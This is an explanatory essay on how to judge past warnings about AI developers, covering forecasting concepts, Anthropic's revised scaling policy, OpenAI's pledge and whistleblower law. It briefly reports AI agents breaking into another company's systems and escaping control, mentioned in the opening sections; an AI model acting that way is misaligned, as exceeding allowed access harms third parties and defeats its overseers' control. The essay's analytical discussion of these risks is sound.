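# Judging past warnings about AI developers

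## AI developers, the warnings made about them, and how a forecast is judged

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. For about a decade, employees, researchers and campaigners have warned that such companies would lose control of their systems, neglect security or break their promises. The warnings range from ordinary corporate failures to human extinction. Deciding which of them deserved belief is part of the older problem of how to judge a forecast, whether or not its outcome is known yet.

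Public verdicts on the warnings have shifted within a few years, and they have tended to shift with the news.

### The verdicts of 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a leading scientist at OpenAI, left the company. That week the news site Axios ran a column under the headline *Doomers have lost the AI fight*. "Doomer" is a usually unfriendly nickname for a person who thinks AI may destroy humanity. Axios mostly meant that the doomers had lost influence. Sutskever had been the last influential leader at OpenAI known to question the push by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to release AI products fast, and all of Altman's competitors had by then adopted the same approach. Axios was less definite about whether the doomers were wrong. It said their scenarios looked "increasingly far-fetched" as the public got used to the limits of the available tools, but that the catastrophe "could still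 happen". The column also described AI ethicists, who had warned about bias and falsehood. Companies had sidelined them too, even though Axios judged that the dangers they pointed to had grown, so a group's loss of influence does not show that its warnings were wrong.

A TechCrunch article from the start of 2025, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, reached a similar verdict, describing the warnings as "drowned out" by the industry's more prosperous vision of the technology. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI, went further, declaring that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reprinted his reasons, which were mainly about the market. He argued that five large American companies were competing hard, that none had taken all the power, and that AI models still did not set their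 own goals. Sacks acknowledged that this could change. His argument has some force against the fear that one company's model would dominate all the others, but almost none against the fear that developers in a hurry will be careless, since close competition is a common reason for expecting carelessness.

By the autumn of 2026 many commentators had come to side with those who had warned about AI. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there is an infestation. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) wrote that for ten years a small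 group of experts had "been proven right". Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, retracted the scepticism he had published in 2015.

Coxon's warning was much like earlier ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, reported that Coxon's posts drew 142 million views on the social network X and stirred members of Congress from both parties, but recalled that many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been telling them similar things for years. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, attributed the stronger response to fear. She cited colleagues at *Fortune* who thought that the Hugging Face incident had given people a tangible example and that worry about jobs and data centres had made them more willing to listen. These help explain why people believed the warning, but only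 the incident is also evidence about whether to believe it.

The new verdict was not unanimous either. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives grow rich. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, said that the industry itself had imposed the extinction story. Both may be right about who gains from the story, but that would not settle whether it is true.

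For either the 2024 verdict or the 2026 verdict to be sound, both would have to be about the same claim, and they are not. Axios was writing about who held influence in Silicon Valley, and Sacks about the number of competitors. Bregman's examples concern what AI models can do, and he says the worriers were right about "AI capabilities". Futrelle was writing about agents that had escaped control. A person could accept all four accounts without contradiction. To reach a sound verdict, someone would have to choose one claim, consider what evidence bore on it at the time, and count both the failures and the successes of the people who made such claims. Neither Sutskever's departure nor the number of people who read Coxon's posts was evidence about whether AI systems would one day escape human control.

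### Who the developers are, and who warns about them

The usual list of leading developers has nine companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices twice a year, covers five American or American-owned companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one French company (Mistral). xAI has since become SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. In July 2026, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

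The people who warn about these companies differ in what they can see and in what they stand to gain.

Insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors and directors with non-public knowledge, have access to the most information. Evan Hubinger, a current employee who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, feared that the technology could wipe out humanity. VandeHei and Allen point out that such people might know something the public does not, because the large laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them and have early data on the models that will follow.

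Outside researchers usually see less than insiders do, though some get access by invitation. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion for an independent group, warned that companies could "paper over" such problems in future. Many more outside researchers share some form of the broader worry about AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher.

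Campaigners openly advocate a particular policy. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the best-known warning of this kind, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. The Future of Life Institute is both a campaigner and a grader. It calls its Index impartial but also says the Index is meant to put "reputational pressure" on companies. In July 2026 it warned that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

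The remaining warnings come from rival companies and the developers' own executives, and one person can be both a rival and an executive. Amodei left OpenAI over ethical concerns and now runs Anthropic, one of its main competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that he puts the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, and that he had raised $7.3 billion to develop AI. Many readers find that combination suspicious. The warnings may be advertising, since a product that could end the world would seem capable of ordinary office work, or they may be a bid for rules that only large companies can meet. Alexander replies that the leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote. If he is right about the dates, the belief cannot have come from the companies' present interests, though those interests may still affect how often an executive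 repeats it and to whom.

### A rain forecast

Weather forecasters make predictions every day and learn the result the next, so the basic ideas are easiest to see in their work.

Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of every 100. The base rate of rain is then 30%. A base rate is how often an event of a given kind happens in a comparable group of cases. A visitor who knows nothing else about tomorrow should put the chance of rain at 30%. A forecaster who has looked at the clouds may do better and say 70%. That is a probability forecast, and one day cannot prove it right or wrong, because a 70% chance of rain leaves a 30% chance that the day stays dry.

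A weather forecaster can be tested over many days. If it rained on about 70 of every 100 days for which she said 70%, her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If it rained on only 40, she overstates the risk. Calibration is necessary for a useful forecast but not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who said 30% every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

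That decision is a yes or a no. Suppose the forecaster now simply tells people on some mornings to take an umbrella and on other mornings keeps quiet. Each day then ends in one of four ways, and over 100 days her record might look like this:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| **She warned** | 24 correct warnings | 14 false alarms |
| **She kept quiet** | 6 misses | 56 correct silences |

She warned before 24 of the 30 wet days (80%) and 14 of the 70 dry ones (20%). When she warned, rain followed 63% of the time, often enough that most people would keep listening to her.

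If the same forecaster moved to a desert town where it rains on only 30 days in 1,000, and her skill stayed the same, she would still warn before 80% of the wet days, or 24 of them. She would also raise false alarms on 20% of the 970 dry days, or 194 of them. About eight in nine of her warnings would be wrong, because rain is rare there. For the same reason, a long run of false alarms about a rare disaster does not by itself show that the person raising them has poor judgment. Nor does a good record of predicting rain during a monsoon show skill, since anyone could achieve it.

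Each of these steps is harder with AI developers. A large technology company is likely to suffer some security breach within five years anyway, so someone who warns of one earns little credit when it happens. Human extinction has no group of comparable cases from which to take a base rate. Futrelle's cockroaches illustrate a case between these two. People can infer many cockroaches from one because they have long experience of kitchens, but in the summer of 2026 nobody had comparable experience of runaway AI agents.

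Stated probabilities also need careful reading. On Amodei's figures, humanity has a 75% to 90% chance of avoiding destruction by AI, so its survival so far is the outcome he thought most likely and does not refute him. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, that *if* anyone builds superhuman AI by current methods, everyone dies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, marked the book's first anniversary "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". The joke is consistent with the claim, because a year of survival tests it only if somebody has built such a system in that time. The Future of Life Institute's warning about weakened commitments is much narrower, and a reader can check it now by comparing a company's old policy with its new one.

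People notice some outcomes more than others. A correct warning makes a good story after a disaster, and a miss may prompt an inquiry. False alarms about AI often give no date, so there is no day on which they have clearly failed. Correct silences are almost invisible, because newspapers do not report the absence of an accident that nobody predicted. A reader who relies on the news therefore sees mainly the left-hand column of the table, the cases where harm occurred, and cannot tell from those alone whether a warner is any good.

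### Three questions about a warning

Any warning about a developer raises three questions. Was it justified, meaning well supported by the evidence available to the warner at the time? Was it borne out, meaning that later events matched it? And how much should it raise trust in the same person's next warning?

Whether a warning was justified is a separate question from whether it came true. If a man predicts rain because he dreamt of a flood, and it rains the next day, his warning came true but was not justified. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance of rain because her screen showed a storm front made a justified warning, even if the front turned aside.

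One correct warning is real but weak evidence that a forecaster deserves trust. Suppose a newcomer to the town is equally likely to be the skilled forecaster in the table or a fraud who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to warn. She warns, and it rains. The skilled forecaster warns before 80% of wet days and the fraud before 50%, so the success favours skill by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. The chance that she is skilled rises from 50% to about 62%. Ten correct calls in a row, counting silences as well as warnings, would favour skill by 1.6 to the tenth power, or about 110 to 1.

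The larger number holds only if the ten predictions are separate tests, and predictions about AI often are not. Bregman writes that the people who called it right a decade ago made "one spectacularly successful bet", that the curve of AI progress would keep rising. Many predictions about chatbots, coding agents and investment follow from that bet, so they tend to come true or fail together. Ten such successes are better evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than ten independent successes. They are also successes at predicting the technology, not the conduct of companies. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would regularly be talking to chatbots. That is a good reason to listen to his next forecast of what AI will be able to do, but only his warnings about companies can show whether he can also tell which company will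 neglect its security.

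## Turning a warning into a claim that can be checked

A warning can't count for or against the person who gave it until it is stated in a way that could turn out false. Coxon's accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" expresses a fear, but it doesn't specify what either company would have to do, or by what date, to prove it wrong. Most warnings start out this way, because people warn to make others act, and a slogan does that better than a forecast. Whoever wants to judge the warning usually has to make it precise later.

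### The five parts

Take a common complaint, that AI companies will drop their safety promises once the promises become expensive. A reader who wants to check it has to fill in five things:

1. Who will do or suffer what: Anthropic will remove from its published policy the commitment to pause training when its safeguards fall short.
2. By when: 31 December 2026.
3. On what condition: provided that no law has made such a pause compulsory by then.
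4. With what probability: 70%.
5. What evidence would settle it: the text of the policy on Anthropic's website on that date.

The details are only an illustration, but each part solves a problem. Without a date, the claim could never be shown false, because the event might still happen. If the condition isn't met, the claim is void, like a bet on a cancelled match. The probability is a number because "likely" means 55% to one person and 95% to another, and scoring rules only work with numbers. The last part, which forecasters call the resolution criteria, matters most when the two sides dislike each other.

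Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, write that the target of a forecast commonly has to be "well specified and unambiguously evaluable" for the forecast to be useful. In their best example, from 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Most other forecasters had tried to predict "machine intelligence" in general, which had no agreed measure, and had done badly.

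A precise claim can be a poor match for the original warning, though. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* is a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The answer was yes if, before 1 January 2026, at least one of the three companies announced a pause of any length in all training runs above a certain size and cited safety as the reason. That rule leaves little to argue about, but a one-day pause with a press release would have counted, while a secret year-long pause would not. None of the three made such an announcement, so anyone who had predicted one by then was wrong.

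A critic who fills in missing details of another person's warning is responsible for those details. If Coxon gave no date, a critic who adds 2027 and then declares in 2028 that Coxon was wrong has refuted only the date the critic added. It is better to ask the person who gave the warning what they meant, or to try several readings and see whether the verdict changes.

### Four claims in one warning

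Suppose a former employee warns that a company ignores its own security rules, that it will scrap them when a rival catches up, that somebody will then steal its best model, and that thousands of people will die. This warning contains four claims, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that the company ignores its rules is about what it does now, so documents, audits and witnesses could settle it today, although most of them are inside the company. In November 2025 the AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin published a long attack on Anthropic. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, one of his charges was that the company had put concealed clauses in severance agreements to stop former employees from criticising it. Anyone with access to the agreements could check this without forecasting anything.

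The warning that the company will scrap its rules is a claim about its future conduct. Readers can check it against what the company later does and publishes. That evidence may take a long time to arrive, because no one can test a promise to act in an emergency until an emergency happens.

The theft is a future event that depends on thieves and luck as well as on the company, so it may happen to a careful company and not to a careless one. Incident reports and investigations can show that a theft took place, but the absence of a report is weaker evidence that none did, because a theft can go undetected.

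A predicted number of deaths is a claim about the scale of harm. Checking it requires a threshold fixed beforehand and a way to decide what caused the deaths. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe, and added that an AI model must have directly caused the harm and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. Anyone can count deaths, but applying the last condition means judging what would have happened without the model. Anthropic dropped the figures from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It refers instead to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and says it uses the term in its plain meaning. That wording may describe the worry better, but two honest people could now disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

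Proving one claim does not prove or disprove the other three. An employee whose documents show that a company ignored its security rules has not yet shown how many people would die, and what the documents show would still be true if the predicted theft never happened.

### Tetlock's list of excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades and later asked them about the ones that had failed. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) lists seven defences they gave, each of which is sometimes fair.

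| Defence | How it might sound about AI | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The condition never held | "I said *if* they built it this way." | The forecaster stated the condition in advance, and others can check whether it held. |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody foresaw that election result." | The shock would have upset rival forecasts too. |
| It almost happened | "They came very close to dropping the rule." | Records from the time show how close. |
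| Only the timing was off | "They will do it, just later." | The delay is short beside the original period, and the forecaster names a new date. |
| Nobody can predict such things | "The industry is chaos." | The forecaster said so beforehand and claims no credit for successes either. |
| It was the right mistake | "Better a false alarm than a disaster." | It defends the decision to speak, not the probability given. |
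| The unlikely outcome happened | "I only said 80%." | The forecaster did give a figure, and such surprises are about as common as the figures imply. |

Tetlock found that experts used these defences mainly when they had been wrong. Experts whose forecasts had come true seldom volunteered that they had almost been mistaken. A fair test of any defence is therefore whether the forecaster would accept it from an opponent.

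Two of them, "it almost happened" and "only the timing was off", would be respectable in the case of Anthropic because they would accurately describe events. Suppose someone had predicted at the start of 2024 that, by the end of 2025, the company would drop its commitment to pause. The change came on 24 February 2026, so this two-year forecast would have been wrong by eight weeks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had started pushing for it in February 2025, which was within the forecast period.

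Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is harder to accept. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, after the change, Yudkowsky asked people checking his cynicism to "tally only how things *end up*", and not to call him wrong whenever a company made a hopeful promise. He is right that an untested promise does not refute a cynic. But unless someone specifies when an outcome is final, every broken promise counts as evidence for his view, and no kept promise counts against it because it could still be broken later.

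### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Developers' promises need the same five parts as predictions, or outsiders cannot tell whether the promises were kept. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

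The pledge specified a company and a period, but OpenAI did not publish a schedule or the total needed to calculate the 20%, and did not say whose work would count. On a strict reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 and could count safety research done elsewhere in the company. Someone who predicted in 2023 that OpenAI would not keep the pledge has good reason to feel vindicated, but cannot prove from public records that the prediction was right.

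### What Anthropic committed to, before and after

Anthropic's commitment was far more precise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the policy's versions by the research group GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

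One example of the change is how Anthropic treats an AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, required at least the ASL-4 security standard for such a model, which meant protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by state-level attackers. The policy of February 2026 has two columns for the same danger. One lists the company's own plans, which include ambitious security research, complete logs of its internal AI development and regular reports on risk. The other lists recommendations for the whole industry, including protection against well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic writes there that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations.

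Not everything became looser. The company said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, which is easier to check than most of what it dropped. The newer goals are targets on which Anthropic will grade itself, "not hard commitments". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, keeps the same main parts.

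A carelessly worded warning could be judged true or false on the same facts. The prediction "Anthropic will remove its commitment to pause" came true in February. A similar prediction, "Anthropic will train a model in breach of its own rules", did not come true that day, because the company rewrote the rules before it reached the higher levels. It had always reserved the right to revise them. The old policy also had an exception for competition: if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Mowshowitz reads the change as meaning that the company is now willing to cross such a threshold first.

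### The reasons, and the argument about the word "commit"

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not put the hardest safeguards in place alone. A report from the research institute RAND described the top level of security as "currently not possible". Behind these reasons was the argument that if the careful companies pause and the others do not, the least careful set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments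 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky wrote that the main reason was design flaws in the policy, and that the political disappointment was no longer new by then. Leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed theft in that time without a pause, perhaps of years, or an equally large sacrifice. He thought such a pause would be a mistake while others continued.

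Anthropic's hopes in 2023 were predictions, and the company concedes that some failed. Its appeal to the political climate is the "outside shock" defence, which is partly fair because interest in regulation was near its height when the company wrote the first version. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, answered that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when conditions are bad.

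Much of the quarrel is about what Anthropic's staff had led others to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". In 2023 Hubinger scolded a critic who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. In 2026 he replied that he had only been describing where the policy's lines were, and had not said that they would never move. His words can be read that way, but most people don't use "commit" in that sense. Some of his colleagues conceded more. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, said the company's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had sounded much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this "pretty poor judgement". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

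The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests about whether the change itself was right. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for having promised it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, is more worried about what comes next. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. A reader could test this prediction by listing what each developer promised in February 2026 and comparing that list with what each promises two years later. The Future of Life Institute's finding in July that the largest developers had weakened key commitments fits the prediction, but does not show that one company's retreat caused another's.

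### Who predicted it

Once Anthropic had changed its policy, many people said that they had seen it coming. Their claims are of very unequal quality.

The clearest record is a question Habryka opened on the betting market Manifold in October 2023, after an argument with Hubinger: *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments ... cause them to pause scaling ...?* The answer would be yes if the commitments in force that month caused Anthropic to pause the development of more powerful models for at least a month. Habryka and Hubinger would decide the answer together, with five named people in reserve in case they disagreed. When someone asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments, Habryka replied that clearly stronger replacements would count as a yes and a mixed set of changes as a no. One surviving copy of the market shows an 11% chance of a pause. Mowshowitz reported that the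 chance was close to zero by April 2026.

The low price does not show that traders expected a broken promise, because the answer could be no for two reasons. Anthropic might abandon its ASL-3 security commitments, or it might meet them on time and have no need to pause. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. Habryka's question was good for settling his argument with Hubinger, but not for finding out who had foreseen the events of February 2026.

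Some predictions failed. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause, but no pause is on record. Hubinger gave no figure, so nobody can say how wrong he was. A cynical prediction from a commenter under Habryka's market also failed. The commenter thought it "fairly likely" that Anthropic would find dangerous capabilities, pause for a month or two, make a token effort at safety and then carry on.

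Habryka's other prediction was closer to what happened. He says he told people repeatedly, online and in person, that Anthropic could not make its models safe from state-backed hackers and would change the ASL-4 security thresholds before it had to meet them. The prediction specifies the company, the act and the order of events, and the reason he gave is close to Karnofsky's. But the wording comes from a comment he wrote under Karnofsky's essay after the outcome, and it includes no probability.

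The best written forecast is *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He considered a scenario in which developers build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. He put the chance that they would show its risk to humanity's survival was very low at under 20%, and he expected that no company would hold back on its own merely because it could not show this. He reasoned that a long pause would destroy a company's competitiveness, and that the leaders of a relatively responsible company would conclude that the world was better off with them in the race. Thirteen months later, Anthropic gave almost the same argument in its policy.

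Even so, February 2026 did not settle Greenblatt's forecast, which concerns what companies do when they build such an AI and runs to January 2029. He noted that Anthropic had never clearly committed to producing a safety case of that standard, but he did not predict that it would rewrite its policy. He did foresee the reasoning, which is arguably more useful to know in advance than the date. He also thought that a pause by Anthropic would be bad in most scenarios, so his forecast was not necessarily a criticism of the company.

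Yudkowsky's claim has the weakest written record. He wrote that people should notice he had been "right to call it empty". In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader looked for an earlier statement in which he had called it that and found none. Habryka answered that he had heard Yudkowsky make several predictions of this kind in 2024, at a gathering of at least 30 people. The reader reasonably replied that those people should give Yudkowsky credit, but that everyone else lacks his exact words, his degree of confidence and the other predictions he made that day. Habryka suggested asking two or three of those present what they remembered. If their separate accounts agreed, they would be much stronger evidence than Habryka's alone.

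The same reader gave Samin "very good standing" to say "I told you so" because of the November 2025 essay *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. The date favours Samin, because the essay came three months before the change. Its title, however, is a conditional judgement of Anthropic's character, with no deadline. It supports the general expectation that Anthropic would go back on its word, but other broken promises would have fitted it equally well.

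Yudkowsky has also offered a general rule. As far as he could recall, every AI company that promises to do something safe and expensive later has backed out when the time came, with the exception of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Such a sweeping rule has the merit of being easy to test. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards count against it, because the company promised in 2023 to adopt stricter protections at a certain level of danger and introduced them in 2025. Defenders of the rule can reply that these protections were not very expensive, and Anthropic does describe the cost as reasonable. But then the rule needs a definition of "expensive" that does not depend on whether the company kept its promise.

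### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) justifiably calls the signers a rare coalition. They include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, Nate Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also singles out Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement for faster AI development. People who agree on so little else are unlikely to share one motive, but they could still all be wrong, so the statement has to be judged on its evidence.

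The warning makes several kinds of claim in three sentences. The signers say Anthropic has "weakened its safety pledges". This is a claim about practice, and the two versions of the policy support it for the commitment to pause. The signers add that Anthropic did so "quietly". That does not fit the February change, which the company announced in a public post, explained to *TIME* and listed in the policy's changelog. It may fit earlier edits. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* used the same word in May 2025, and a reader could check it by comparing the older versions with what Anthropic said about them at the time. The signers also say the company "races to build" self-improving AI first. This claim is partly about practice and partly about motive, and Anthropic's research and releases are better evidence of the practice than of the motive.

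The conclusion that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" includes no threshold for what counts as safe. A reader could cite the company's grade from the Future of Life Institute for or against it, since the grade was the highest in the index but only a C+. The conclusion also isn't a forecast, so later events cannot strictly confirm it.

A signer could fix that with one sentence, such as "There is an 80% chance that by the end of 2027 Anthropic will be using a model that meets the company's own threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research, without the security against state-backed thieves that it recommends to the rest of the industry." The evidence should not be hard to find, because Anthropic has promised that its risk reports will address any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations, and its plan for models at that threshold includes a review of those reports by at least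 one disinterested outsider.

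## Justified when made, or borne out later

If a signer of the November statement published that 80% forecast about Anthropic, readers could judge that day whether the signer's evidence justified it. They would have to wait until the end of 2027 to learn whether it was borne out. Many disputes about past warnings come from confusing these two judgments.

A warning is justified only at the probability that the warner's evidence supports. It is borne out only if later events meet the resolution criteria. Because justification depends on the speaker's evidence, the same warning can be justified when it comes from an engineer who has read the access logs and unjustified when it comes from a stranger who is guessing. A person's evidence should include whatever they could easily have obtained, since people could otherwise protect their opinions by avoiding evidence against them.

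Suppose two people each warn that thieves will steal a developer's best model within a year.

| | Thieves steal the model | No theft |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | An engineer finds that 300 employees share one password to the model's files, and warns the board. Thieves get in with the password. | The engineer finds the same password and gives the same warning. No thief happens to try it that year. |
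| **Not justified** | A commentator who knows nothing about the company's security, but dislikes its chief executive, predicts a theft. A supplier's employee walks out with a copy. | The commentator makes the same prediction, and nothing happens. |

The engineer's judgement is equally good in both columns, and the commentator's is equally bad. Someone who judged them only by the result would praise both after a theft and neither after a year without one. Psychologists call this habit outcome bias.

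### Why a 5% warning can be worth acting on

A person can warn of something without expecting it to happen. If companies with similar faults have a model stolen about one year in 20, the engineer should put the chance of a theft at about 5%. She would be justified in warning of a 5% chance, but not a 60% chance. A year without a theft is then very weak evidence against her warning. Even if someone gave 20 separate warnings, each of which really had a 5% chance of coming true, there would be about a 36% chance that none did.

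Whether to act on such a warning depends on the cost of the precaution (C), the loss it would prevent (L), and the probability of that loss (p). The average loss without the precaution is p × L, and the precaution costs C whether or not the loss would have occurred. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose a developer can prevent an accident costing $1 billion by delaying a release, at a cost of $20 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 2%, which is $20 million divided by $1 billion. A warning of a 5% chance therefore justifies the delay, because going ahead would lose $50 million on average. In 19 cases out of 20, the accident would not have happened even without the delay, and each time somebody will complain that the company wasted $20 million. But over 20 such cases, the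 company would spend $400 million on delays and avoid, on average, one loss of $1 billion.

The probability and the recommendation should be judged separately. If the delay cost $100 million, the threshold for justifying it would be 10%, so the engineer could be right about the 5% but wrong to ask for the delay. Tetlock's experts who said they had made "the right mistake" were in effect appealing to this threshold rule.

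### What the rule leaves out

The simple form of the rule assumes that the precaution always works. If the delay would prevent only half of such accidents, the developer gets half the benefit for the same money and the threshold doubles to 4%. If it would prevent only a quarter, the threshold is 8%, and a warning of a 5% chance no longer justifies the delay. A single company's precautions often prevent only some accidents, because a rival may release something similar.

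The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the precaution would otherwise suffer the loss. A developer that expected to bear only $200 million of the billion, with other people bearing the rest, would calculate a threshold of 10% and ignore a warning of a 5% risk. The threshold for everyone taken together is still 2%, so a company and its critics can agree on the probability, calculate correctly and still disagree about the delay.

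Averages are a poor guide to losses from which nobody recovers. A company that a loss would bankrupt has reason to act even when the probability is below the threshold, and human extinction is the extreme case. But very large losses make the rule too easy to satisfy. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, a $20 million delay is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 500,000, and nobody has evidence about AI developers precise enough to distinguish that from zero. Someone who imagined a big enough disaster could justify almost anything. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, raised a related worry in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He thought that people who were almost sure AI would destroy humanity came to believe that this justified any action in the present, and overlooked harms such as giving governments powers they would never hand back. Those harms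 should be counted in C.

A developer usually has choices besides going ahead and delaying, so a warning too weak to justify a delay can still justify looking into it. Suppose the warning gives only a 1% chance of an accident, below the threshold for delaying, so that going ahead would cost $10 million on average. If a $2 million test could reveal whether the release would cause the accident, running the test and delaying only if the result was bad would cost $2.2 million on average.

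### What the law requires a warner to believe

Legislators have protected people who give warnings they could reasonably believe, because a law that protected only those who turned out to be right would be little use to anyone who had to speak early.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, forbids the largest AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals either a breach of the law's own rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that stems from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines that risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people,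 or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The definition sets no minimum probability, so a 5% chance might well qualify, though a court would have to decide whether it was "material".

SB 53 goes further than California's general whistleblower law by protecting reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the general law covers only violations of the law. SB 53 does not specify when the belief has to be reasonable, but another California statute does, for workers who leave an unsafe workplace in an emergency. According to the copy on CounselStack, the test in that statute is what a reasonable person would conclude "under the circumstances known to the employee at the time".

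The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive sets a similar test in its chapter *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, which protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information they reported was "true at the time of reporting". Read strictly, "at the time of reporting" applies to the truth of the information, not to the reasonableness of the belief. But the directive's preamble makes clear that the belief is judged by the information available to the person at the time, and that people who make honest mistakes keep their protection.

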